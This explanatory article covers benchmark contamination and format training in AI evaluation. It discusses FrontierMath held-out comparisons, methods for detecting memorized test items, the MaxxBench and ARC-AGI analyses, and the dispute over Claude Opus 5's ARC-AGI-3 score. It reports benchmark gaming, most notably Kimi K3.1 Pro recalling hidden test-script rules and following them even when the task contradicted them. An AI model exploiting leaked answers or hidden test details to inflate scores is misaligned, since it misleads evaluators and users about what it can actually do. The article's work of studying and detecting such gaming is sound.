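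#### Choosing the controls

The control should be about as good as the model under suspicion, because a model that solves almost none or almost all of the problems can't have much of a gap. xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, so it would be useless as a control. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1–3, so it would be a reasonable control for GPT-5.4 Pro. If the two models' scores are far apart, Epoch should compare odds instead of percentages, as with the gaps on ARC-AGI.

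The two models should also be tested under the same conditions. In November 2025, Epoch raised its limit on how much text a model may process to ten times the old one, so it would have to retest any control it had run only under the old limit. It also marked ten of Gemini 3 Pro's 290 answers as wrong because Google's servers kept returning errors. Those problems should be left out of both models' scores.

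Even with a good control, the comparison isn't very precise. In Tiers 1–3, if two models' results on each problem have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated effect is again about 7.5 points. The control removes the error caused by unequal difficulty, but its own results add random error. Averaging five controls would reduce the standard error to about 5.8 points. Adding more would help little, because the number of held-out problems would still limit the precision.

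The controls may be somewhat contaminated too, because Google and Anthropic have received the private questions through their APIs during testing, and Claude Opus 4.7 helped with the review. If this exposure raised a control's score mostly on the problems whose answers OpenAI has, the method would underestimate the effect of OpenAI's access. If it raised scores equally on both groups of problems, its effect would mostly cancel out.

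Running an open-weight model on another company's servers would avoid this problem. Epoch did this with DeepSeek-V3.2 for data security, using Fireworks' servers. But errors on those servers limited the test to 100 randomly chosen problems from Tiers 1–3. About 18 of them would be held out, too few for a useful comparison on their own.

Epoch should already have most of the results it needs, since it knows which problems it held out and which ones each model solved. It would only have to publish two percentages for each control model, as it has done for OpenAI's models. This would reveal nothing about any individual problem.

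### When models solve nearly everything

Scores have risen so quickly that the comparison may soon be useless for the newest models. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in Epoch's tests on the corrected version, according to The Decoder. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. 量子位 reported that Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

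OpenAI's figure matches a score of 40 out of 41 on the private problems. If that was Astra's score, it missed at most one held-out problem, regardless of which problems OpenAI has. That would mean it solved at least 12 of 13 (92%) if Epoch now holds out 13 problems, or at least 19 of 20 (95%) if Epoch still holds out 20.

Such a score is strong evidence that Astra can solve problems of this kind without the official answers. Fable 5's result supports this, since it solved most of the tier even though Anthropic never had OpenAI's access to the answer key. Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said Astra's solution was quite close to his own, whereas earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts.

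A model could also do well on a held-out problem because it was trained on it. OpenAI's servers have received the questions in several rounds of testing, and its best models can now solve nearly all of them. If the company had kept the questions, it could have generated the answers itself and trained a later model on them. To rule this out, Epoch would have to test Astra on problems that it first sent to OpenAI after Astra's training had ended.

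Astra's score is also weak evidence about earlier models. Even if GPT-5.4 Pro had memorized 41 answers in March 2026, a stronger model could still solve the same problems without memorized answers six months later. A near-perfect score also makes any effect of memorization hard to measure. A model that can solve 95% of new problems would gain at most five points by memorizing the entire answer key, which is less than one standard error in any of these comparisons.

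Epoch has since turned to problems that have no answer key. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, writing in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check the proof. Every developer can read the questions, but no sponsor could have received the answers, because nobody had them. Astra solved two of the 68. A developer could still spend a much larger budget working on the problems before a test, then train its next model on any proofs it found.

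## Detecting earlier exposure from a model's answers

Epoch could compare two groups of FrontierMath problems because it knew which answers OpenAI had. Most evaluators don't know what a developer has kept or trained on, so they can only examine the model's replies. Researchers have devised several ways to look for memorized test questions in those replies, but most work best on open-weight models, and some don't work on closed models at all.

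### How much contamination raises a score

The most direct way to measure the effect of contamination is to contaminate a model on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this with MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the whole test. They used five model sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies.

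Models that had seen ten or fewer copies of the test scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

The contaminated models had memorized solutions without learning any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, the models solved at most 0.04% of them, the same as uncontaminated models.

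The test's share of the training text probably matters more than the number of copies. MATH contains about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the same share would take more than 140,000 copies. By that measure, a few stray copies in a web crawl would hardly affect a leading model's score.

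The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the largest of these models is thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, which may need far fewer repetitions to memorize a text. Second, Schaeffer and colleagues added the test only to the first stage of training, but a developer that picks difficult prompts from its logs would use them in a later stage, where the datasets are much smaller and each question makes up a larger share.

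In experiments on models that had seen the MATH test, more training on new web text weakened their memory of it. Further training on MATH's official practice problems made the test solutions more predictable to models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, but less predictable to models that had seen more, apparently because it overwrote what they had memorized. A drop in a model's score after such training may therefore mean that the model is forgetting the test.

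Memorized solutions were also fragile. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. A single wrong token can derail a model that is reciting a solution, and a longer solution gives more chances for this to happen. An evaluator could try the same comparison on a closed model if its API lets users set the temperature. But these small models couldn't solve the problems without memorized solutions, whereas a capable model that strays from one may still work out the answer.

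Contamination showed up much earlier in the models' probabilities than in their scores. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, so researchers can measure how well it predicts the official solutions. After training on a single copy of the test, almost all the models predicted them better than an uncontaminated model could with unlimited computing power, if the trend that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted continues that far. A tester who can see these probabilities may find a leak too small to change the score.

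### What each method requires

The methods differ mainly in the access they need:

| Method | What the tester needs | Possible through a closed API? |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a half-shown question | The model's replies | Yes, but finished models rarely recite |
| Comparing original and shuffled order | Probabilities for text she supplies | Usually not |
| Looking for a marker string | The training data, or the model's replies | Only by asking the model for the string |
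| Writing new twins of the questions | The model's replies | Yes |
| Altering known tasks | The model's replies | Yes |
| Letting a base model write on past its answer | A base model and control over when it stops | No |

#### Completing a half-shown question

The tester shows the model the first half of a question, asks for the rest, and compares the result with the original. With multiple-choice questions, she can show the question without its options and ask the model to list them. The right answer is weak evidence of earlier exposure, because a competent model can work it out. But if the model also lists the same three wrong options in the same order, it has very likely seen the question.

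False positives occur because many questions have predictable endings. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* objects to the method because the half that the tester supplies may be enough to guess the rest. Liu and colleagues also reported in 2025 that language models may complete a text word for word without having been explicitly trained on it. The tester can estimate how often this happens by running the same probe on similar questions she has just written.

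False negatives are probably more common. Developers train their models to answer questions rather than continue their text, and may also train them not to repeat long passages. A model can also memorize an answer without memorizing the question's wording. The method works through a closed API, but using it sends the questions to the developer again.

#### Comparing the original and shuffled order

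A published test is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model should assign it no higher probability than any other order, unless the model was trained on the file and learned which question follows which. Oren and colleagues based a statistical test on this idea in 2023.

The tester joins all the questions into one long text and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. She then shuffles the questions and repeats the calculation, say 99 times. If k is the number of shuffles and m the number that the model finds at least as likely as the original, the probability of a result this extreme without contamination is

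p = (1 + m) / (1 + k)

If a model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their original order than in any of 99 shuffled orders, the p-value is 1%. Few other methods let a tester set the false-positive rate in advance. The guarantee fails if the original order isn't arbitrary. For example, if the file runs from easy to hard questions, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having seen it.

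The test can miss contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training or picked them one at a time, so it is poorly suited to detecting leaks through API logs. If an engineer selects 40 of the evaluator's 200 chemistry questions for training, they may not keep any of the file's original order. The test also needs probabilities for text that the customer supplies, which closed APIs generally don't return.

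#### Looking for a marker string

Some test makers put a long random string, often called a canary, in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. An outsider can ask a finished model to repeat the string. If the string has 32 random hexadecimal digits, a model has about one chance in 10³⁸ of guessing it.

A model that repeats the marker must have trained on something that contained it, but not necessarily on the test. The marker may also appear in a paper about the test or in a developer's filtering code. A model that can't repeat the marker may still have trained on the questions, because people often copy them without it. Questions also reach the developer without the marker when an evaluator tests a closed model, since her harness normally sends only the question, not the rest of the file. She could add a marker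 to each prompt, but the developer could then also use it to identify which requests belong to a test.

Searching the training data is more reliable than asking the model. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes such a search through the prompts for one stage of the Nemotron model's training. The researchers looked for the marker string of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test for AI agents, and for any run of 13 tokens that the prompts shared with the test. They found neither. To check the token search, they planted 28 passages from the training data in test questions, and it found all 28. On another test, it flagged 27 tasks, but the shared text was only stock material such as field names and timestamps. Only someone with access to the training data can run these checks, and for a closed model that normally means the developer.

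#### Writing new twins of a test

A tester can write new questions that closely resemble the old ones and compare the model's scores on both. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Scores dropped by up to 13% on their new set, GSM1k, as mentioned in the first section.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions requires only its answers, so this method works on closed models. It also measures how much higher the old score is than it should be, which is what most people want to know. However, a lower score on the new questions could mean that they are harder, and training on the test's format could raise both scores and hide a difference.

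It also needs many questions. Suppose the chemistry evaluator's model can solve half of all new questions and has memorized a fifth of her 200 old ones. It should score 60% on the old set and 50% on 200 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.05

or 5 points, so she would find a statistically significant gap only about half the time. To detect the same ten-point effect 80% of the time, she would need about 400 questions in each set.

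She can at least make sure that neither set is systematically harder. If she writes all the questions before her first test, uses a random half of them in that test and keeps the rest on her computer, she'll have a matched set ready when the developer releases its next model. She can use the reserved questions only once per developer.

#### Finding comparable tasks that already exist

In some fields, a tester can find a comparison set instead of writing one. Yang and colleagues matched 199 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with other bug fixes from the same software projects, choosing fixes with similar dates, sizes and bug description lengths. They discarded pairs in which either description named the file that needed fixing, along with one pair that turned out to involve the same bug, and kept 100 pairs.

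They then gave OpenAI's closed model GPT-4.1 the project's name and the bug's description, without tools or web access, and let it make three guesses about which files the real fix had changed. A model that has memorized the benchmark's fixes should do better on the benchmark's tasks than on the others. GPT-4.1 scored 71% on the benchmark's tasks and 61% on the others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, scored 64% and 57%.

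The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23, which is consistent with anything from no memorization to a great deal. Even a clear gap would have been hard to interpret. The people who compiled SWE-bench Verified selected bugs with clear descriptions, which may make the files easier to find. But the comparison fixes are also public, so the models may have memorized both groups, which would hide some of the effect.

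Yang and colleagues also asked the models to reproduce the changed lines of code, but their program for recognizing copied lines failed its validation check. Both matches it found between DeepSeek's answers and the real fixes were false alarms, and they couldn't show that it would reliably catch real copying. They therefore drew no conclusion from this part of the experiment.

### Letting a base model write on

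The clearest published evidence of test questions in training data comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which found ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base writing out HumanEval. The paper's method works only on base models. A base model has completed the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, but hasn't yet been trained to answer a question and stop.

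The researchers removed every instruction that would normally end a reply, so after answering a test question the model kept writing until it reached a length limit. A model that had memorized the test might write out the questions that come next in the file, while one that had learned only the format would invent more questions in the same style.

They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including every option and the official answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases, and they excluded the questions they had supplied. The prompt contained no part of any question that counted, so this test avoids the main objection to asking a model to complete half-shown questions.

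They tested four base models on 20 public benchmarks. These are the results for four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |

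In one OpenBookQA run, ERNIE's model wrote out 15 more questions after its answer, and 14 of them matched the test completely. In a GSM8K run, it reproduced the worked solutions as well as the answers. This is hard to explain unless the model trained on a copy of the test.

The probe still produces some false positives. On WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous sentences, all four models appeared to leak between 12% and 15% of the questions. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can easily write the other. The researchers warn readers not to count these matches as evidence.

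The strict matching rule also misses some leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more demanding tests and, in some cases, different official solutions. ERNIE's model reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problem descriptions, but only 6.1% of the problems together with their official solutions. A reader who saw only the second figure might think that few of the problems had leaked.

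#### Marking the leaked questions wrong

The researchers then recalculated each model's scores, treating every leaked question as a wrong answer. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. Averaged over all 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's model fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last. MiMo's fell by 5.0 points, DeepSeek's by 1.5 and Hy3's by 1.3. (More than a third of the loss for DeepSeek and Hy3 comes from WinoGrande, where the matches aren't evidence of a leak.)

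The adjustment is harsh because it assumes that a model could not have answered any leaked question without memorizing it. ERNIE's model gets an Anti-Hack score of 3.7% on HumanEval, which is too low to reflect its real programming ability. The 16.6-point drop in its average score is therefore the most that the detected leaks could have added.

The published figures allow a better estimate. From the original score, the adjusted score and the share of questions leaked, one can work out how often ERNIE's model was right on the questions it recited and on the rest:

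| Benchmark | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on recited questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |

If the recited questions were no easier than the others, memorization added about nine points to ERNIE's GPQA score, about five to its GSM8K score and about one to its OpenBookQA score. The GPQA estimate is plausible because the other three models scored between 48% and 51% on that test, close to ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it didn't recite. The true effects could be larger, since ERNIE may have memorized some answers without reciting the questions.

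The leak was most extensive on HumanEval and OpenBookQA, but it could raise the OpenBookQA score only slightly, because the model could answer nearly all the questions without it. The share of a test that a model has memorized is therefore a poor guide to how much its score is inflated.

#### Why the probe doesn't work on closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell assistants, which are base models that have had further training. This training teaches the model to end its reply once it has answered the question, and customers can't switch off the signal that ends the reply. The API also wraps each prompt in markers that separate the customer's text from the model's, so a customer can't simply give the model a page of a test to continue.

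She could ask the model to write the next question in the test, but a refusal or a wrong answer would tell her little, because further training may have taught the model not to recite questions it had memorized. Developers could run the probe on their own base models, from before that training, and publish the share of each test that leaked without showing outsiders the weights. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for such reports to become standard practice.

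### Signs of memorization in finished models

A finished model's answers can also reveal earlier exposure if they include details about a task that nobody gave the model. The best-documented case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a version of the company's Kimi K3 with additional post-training, the training that follows the base-model stage. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers the weights for download, so researchers can run tests on the model that closed APIs don't allow.

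#### Hidden rules in Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests whether an AI agent can complete tasks on a computer by typing commands. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, each task consists of an instruction, a computing environment and a test script. The script checks the agent's work, sometimes against details that the instruction doesn't mention.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, a report R40 Research published on November 3, 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker examined what K3.1 Pro wrote while it worked. (Joachim Schaeffer is not the Schaeffer who led the MATH experiments.) *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* summarizes the findings. In 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 Pro mentioned rules that appear only in the hidden test scripts as if they were part of its instructions, while Kimi K3 never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict such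 a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated part of this work on Terminal-Bench 4.0, using a language model to look for hidden rules in the two models' reasoning. It found possible cases in K3.1 Pro's reasoning during normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, and in K3's on 1 of 63. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

The researchers also wrote the opening of each model's reasoning so that it would go on to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro's lists included hidden rules on 34 of the 66 tasks, and K3's did on 6. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, with no stated limits on how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges from the hidden test script.

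Some of these cases may be good guesses. Choral music has conventional vocal ranges, and a model that knows about harmony could supply them when asked for a list of rules. Kimi K3's six cases may indicate how often this happens, although K3 may also have seen some of the tests. Guesswork can't easily explain why K3.1 Pro did this so much more often, or why it followed a hidden rule that the task contradicted.

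The contrast between the two models is also a clue to when the leak happened. K3.1 Pro is K3 with additional training, so if only K3.1 Pro mentions the rules, it probably learned them in that training. But K3 may have already memorized them, and the additional training may have made the model more likely to mention them. The replies can't show whether Moonshot used the test scripts themselves or material somebody derived from them.

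Closed APIs generally don't let customers write the start of a model's reasoning, and they often return only a summary of it. An outsider can still look for unexplained knowledge in the text the API returns, such as the ARC color codes that appeared in Gemini 3's reasoning. A more promising test is to change the task so that it contradicts a hidden rule, then see which rule the finished work follows. A tester can do this with any model, because she doesn't need to see the reasoning.

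#### Small changes to familiar tasks

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, slightly changes 89 of the 113 programming tasks in an existing test called DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. It updates the official solutions and the marking to match. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's makers wrote the original tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the projects' public code, which limits contamination. A model that understands the tasks should cope with most of the changes, while one that reproduces a learned solution should fail.

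Lo and Lo found that the scores of many agents fell sharply. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models, using the same harness for both versions:

| Result | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original tasks | 83.8% | 75.8% |
| Score on the altered tasks | 68.0% | 62.5% |
| Drop (points) | 15.8 | 13.3 |

Schaeffer and colleagues also found drops when they changed the numbers in MATH problems, but those drops were much larger. Both models still solved more than 60% of the altered tasks, so most of their ability on these tasks doesn't depend on having memorized the originals.

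The drops also don't prove that the models had memorized anything. An extra requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong, so the altered tasks may simply be harder. To check, a tester could have programmers attempt both versions, or make the same kinds of changes to tasks that no model has seen. Without such a comparison, the tester can't tell how much of the 13.3- and 15.8-point drops comes from added difficulty and how much from familiarity. Format training could also cause a drop if a model has practiced on many similar tasks and relies on habits that don't work on the altered ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* presents the MaxxBench results as evidence of tuning to the benchmark, not of leaked test questions.

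This method works through a closed API because the tester only needs to see whether the finished work passes. It can miss contamination in a capable model, which may remember the old solution, notice the change and adapt the code. The tester has to keep the altered versions private, since developers could train on those too.

### Why a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one

How much a result should change a tester's mind depends on how often the method would produce it with and without contamination:

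odds after the result = odds before × P(result if contaminated) / P(result if clean)

Suppose a recitation probe catches one contaminated model in five and wrongly flags one clean model in 1,000. If a tester initially thinks contamination is 50% likely, a positive result should raise her estimate to 99.5%, but a negative one should lower it only to 44%.

These rates are illustrative, but the imbalance is real. Clean models almost never produce long, exact passages from a test that aren't in the prompt, so one such passage can show that the test was in the training data. Contaminated models often fail to produce them too, and in the MATH experiments, models that had seen the whole test ten times scored no better than clean ones. For the same reason, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that a result of 0% doesn't mean the training data were clean. None of its four models recited a complete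 item from MATH-500, a widely copied set of mathematics problems.

Score comparisons are less lopsided. In the chemistry example, the evaluator would detect the leak about half the time, and chance would produce an equally large positive gap in about 2.5% of clean models. If she again starts at even odds, a positive result would raise the probability of a leak to about 95%, and a negative one would lower it to about 34%. But the 95% figure holds only if the old and new questions are equally hard. If the new ones are harder, clean models will produce large gaps much more often, and a positive result will be weaker evidence of a leak.

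A negative result is informative only if the tester knows how often her method finds contamination that is really there. The Nemotron researchers could measure this for their search because they could plant passages and look for them. Outsiders can't plant anything in a closed model's training data, but a developer could add an invented test to the training data of one of several otherwise identical models, then ask outside testers to identify which one was trained on it.

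## Training on the style of a test without its questions

Keeping a test's questions secret doesn't prevent format training, in which a developer trains a model on similar questions of its own. The model may learn a skill that is useful elsewhere, or it may mostly learn how to do well on one kind of test, and the score alone can't show which.

### How developers can make practice tasks

ARC-AGI's public puzzles show anyone what the hidden ones look like. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could exploit this. The developer asks a model to invent new puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model, and can produce millions of puzzles this way.

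A hidden puzzle might require the test-taker to keep the largest shape and paint it red. Even if no practice puzzle has exactly this rule, hundreds may involve picking out a shape by its size or changing its color. A model trained on those puzzles would only have to combine familiar steps, whereas a person new to ARC-AGI would have to discover them.

Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 are harder to imitate, but developers can automate much of that work too. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of puzzle games built with ARC Prize's public software kit. The player draws a path across a grid, and the path must satisfy rules that the player has to discover. For most of the games, an automated system turned a rule written in plain language into code and then generated levels. It discarded 97% of the levels because random play could solve them or they had too many solutions,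 and still had 760 left.

### What a model learns from practice

Ning and colleagues also used the games to measure the effects of format training directly. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 22 games and tested it on 17 private ones with different rules. Its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4. The scoring follows ARC-AGI-3's, where 100 roughly matches human efficiency, and covers the first five levels of each game. A smaller model did not measurably improve after the same training.

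Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On four outside tests, which included breaking invented ciphers and working out physical laws from experiments, the larger model's average rose by 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2). Familiarity with grid games can't easily explain that gain.

But the model seems to have learned more about playing this kind of game than about discovering rules. On eight public games, the researchers compared its scores with and without the rules in the prompt:

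| Qwen3.8-27B | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| After ten rounds of training | 15.9 | 47.7 |

Before training, the model could hardly use the rules even when it had them. After training, it could use them much better but still had trouble finding them for itself, which is the skill ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test.

Testing the model on new levels wouldn't have revealed this practice. In one of the training games, the model went from completing about one level to more than six on boards it had trained on, and from less than one to almost six on new boards with the same rules.

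A score raised by format training still predicts how the model will do on new questions of the same kind, unlike a score raised by memorizing the questions. It becomes misleading when people take it as evidence of a broader ability, such as solving unfamiliar problems.

### Color codes in Gemini 3's reasoning

ARC Prize sends its puzzles to language models as grids of digits, with each digit standing for a color. Its prompt mentions neither ARC-AGI nor the color codes. But when ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included two correct color codes: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

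A model that knew ARC's ten colors but not their numbers would guess both correctly about once in 90 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The codes also differ from the usual numbering of colors in computer terminals, where 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

*ARC Prize 2025* infers that the model's training included a lot of ARC data, enough for it to recognize the puzzles from their layout alone. ARC Prize believes that this kind of familiarity helps models solve the puzzles, but says it can't tell whether the familiarity was accidental or deliberate, or measure how much it helps.

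Google may have trained the model on many artificial puzzles, or only on the public ones. Or the model may have learned the codes from papers and programs about ARC-AGI on the web, without any practice at solving the puzzles. In that case, the effect on its score was probably small. The public puzzles use the same codes as the hidden ones, so the quotation isn't evidence that hidden puzzles leaked.

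ARC Prize could measure part of the effect by replacing the digits with arbitrary letters, which would leave the logic of each puzzle unchanged. A lower score would suggest that the model had relied on the familiar codes. But a model would pass this check if its developer had varied the symbols during training.

Developers sometimes disclose that they train on public ARC puzzles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. Anthropic corrected this in November 2025, saying that it had also trained on the public test set, but not on the semi-private set that produced the reported scores. This training contaminated the public test set and counts as format training for the semi-private set. The correction shows that a developer can misreport its training data by mistake.

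### The dispute over Claude Opus 5

On July 24, 2026, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the previous record of 7.8%. Opus 5's predecessor had scored 1.5% at the start of June (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). ARC Prize attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently.

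The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have trained Opus 5 on similar games, because it developed the model after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, two months after the test's release. It lists synthetic data among the training material, but that could mean many things besides practice games. The timing is weak evidence, because developers could have started practicing for the test in July 2025, when ARC Prize released three sample games.

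Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on the private Witness games. It scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and it improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the same genre, but said the Witness results couldn't show what data Anthropic had used.

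Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that the results didn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. The game with common mechanics might not test novelty, and the poor result on the unusual game might be an exception. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Kamradt wanted detailed results from more unfamiliar tasks before judging how broad the improvement was.

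Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning expected interactive reasoning to develop as coding had. In coding, models first mastered simple benchmarks such as HumanEval, then moved on to harder competitions, and eventually became useful agents.

#### What the later Witness results add

Ning and colleagues tested both models again in late July and early August, with different amounts of help from the harness. Their published scores differ from the 43.4 that Ning had reported earlier, so the two sets of results shouldn't be mixed:

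| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 1.5 | 30.2 | 20 |
| Witness, full harness | 22.8 | 30.6 | 1.3 |
| Witness, raw grid instead of labeled text | 11.0 | 30.3 | 2.8 |
| Witness, minimal harness similar to ARC-AGI-3's | 3.3 | 11.3 | 3.4 |

The full harness describes the board in labeled text and keeps a list of the rules the model has inferred. When the researchers replaced the text with a raw grid like ARC-AGI-3's, Opus 4.8 lost half its score, while Opus 5 lost almost nothing. Much of Opus 5's advantage therefore came from its skill at reading grids, which matters less with the full harness. That skill could have come from training on ARC-like games or from a general improvement.

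The Witness scores may also understate how much Opus 5 improved, because the researchers limited its reasoning to 16,000 tokens and ran Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. But the ratio of 20 makes the improvement look larger than it is, since Opus 4.8 scored so close to zero.

The old record of 7.8% was also a poor guide to what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of a long conversation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing older parts of the conversation raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

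Format training may explain part of Opus 5's jump, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large a part.

### Is it fair to practice?

The case for allowing format training is that every developer can do it. Students practise on past exam papers, and few people call this cheating. ARC Prize itself published training puzzles so that test-takers could learn the basic concepts, and the winner of its 2025 competition relied heavily on artificial puzzles.

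For ARC-AGI-3's official leaderboard, however, ARC Prize wants to discount gains from training on lookalike games, which it calls "domain-specific overfitting". It wants to test models as it tests people, who arrive at its testing center without having practiced. The scores compare models with those people, who played about nine games in a session and got one attempt at each. A model that has practiced on thousands of similar games may need fewer actions than they did without learning faster. If all developers give their models equal practice, the ranking of the models can still be fair, but the comparison with people will be misleading.

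The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet accepts general settings available to all API users, but not harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. ARC Prize can enforce this rule because it runs the tests. It cannot enforce a similar rule on training, because it cannot see whether a developer has trained its model to use the same strategies that ARC Prize would ban from a harness.

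The argument that every developer can practice also depends on all of them doing so. The computing required is unlikely to stop a large company, since the full Witness training run took about 950 processor-hours, or five days on one eight-processor machine. But companies may put very different amounts of effort into a particular test. If only one of two equally capable models has been trained on lookalike material, that model will rank higher. Developers could make such comparisons fairer by disclosing how much of this material they used.

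### Testing whether the skill transfers

If a model has learned a general skill from practice, its scores should also rise on private tests whose format its developer didn't know. Witness is only a partial test of this, because its games resemble ARC-AGI-3's. Witness scores also depend heavily on the harness. On the same private games, Opus 5 scored 11 with the minimal harness and 68 with one that let it write and run code.

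Epoch AI tries to prevent format training by keeping the format secret. Its *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) asks models for the best move in 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, which Epoch doesn't name. The test closely resembles Epoch's Chess Puzzles. If a new model improved much more at chess than at the mystery game, training on chess would be a likely reason.

Epoch doesn't publish the prompt, any example positions or the models' replies, so outsiders can't check the test. This secrecy also gives the least protection against the developers of closed models, who can see the format as soon as Epoch sends them the first position.

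Another approach is to make the hidden tasks unlike the public examples, as ARC Prize did for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize had seen in early trials that narrow preparation can transfer poorly. Researchers designed harnesses around three public games, then tried them on games they hadn't seen. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another.

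### What ARC Prize's changes of format have shown

Models that do well on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles can still do badly on ARC-AGI-3's games, as these scores from ARC Prize show:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are two points apart on the old format, ARC-AGI-2, but 70 points apart on the new one. This doesn't prove that practice had inflated Inkling's ARC-AGI-2 score, because the games in the new format also require other skills, and differences in the harness may account for some of the gap.

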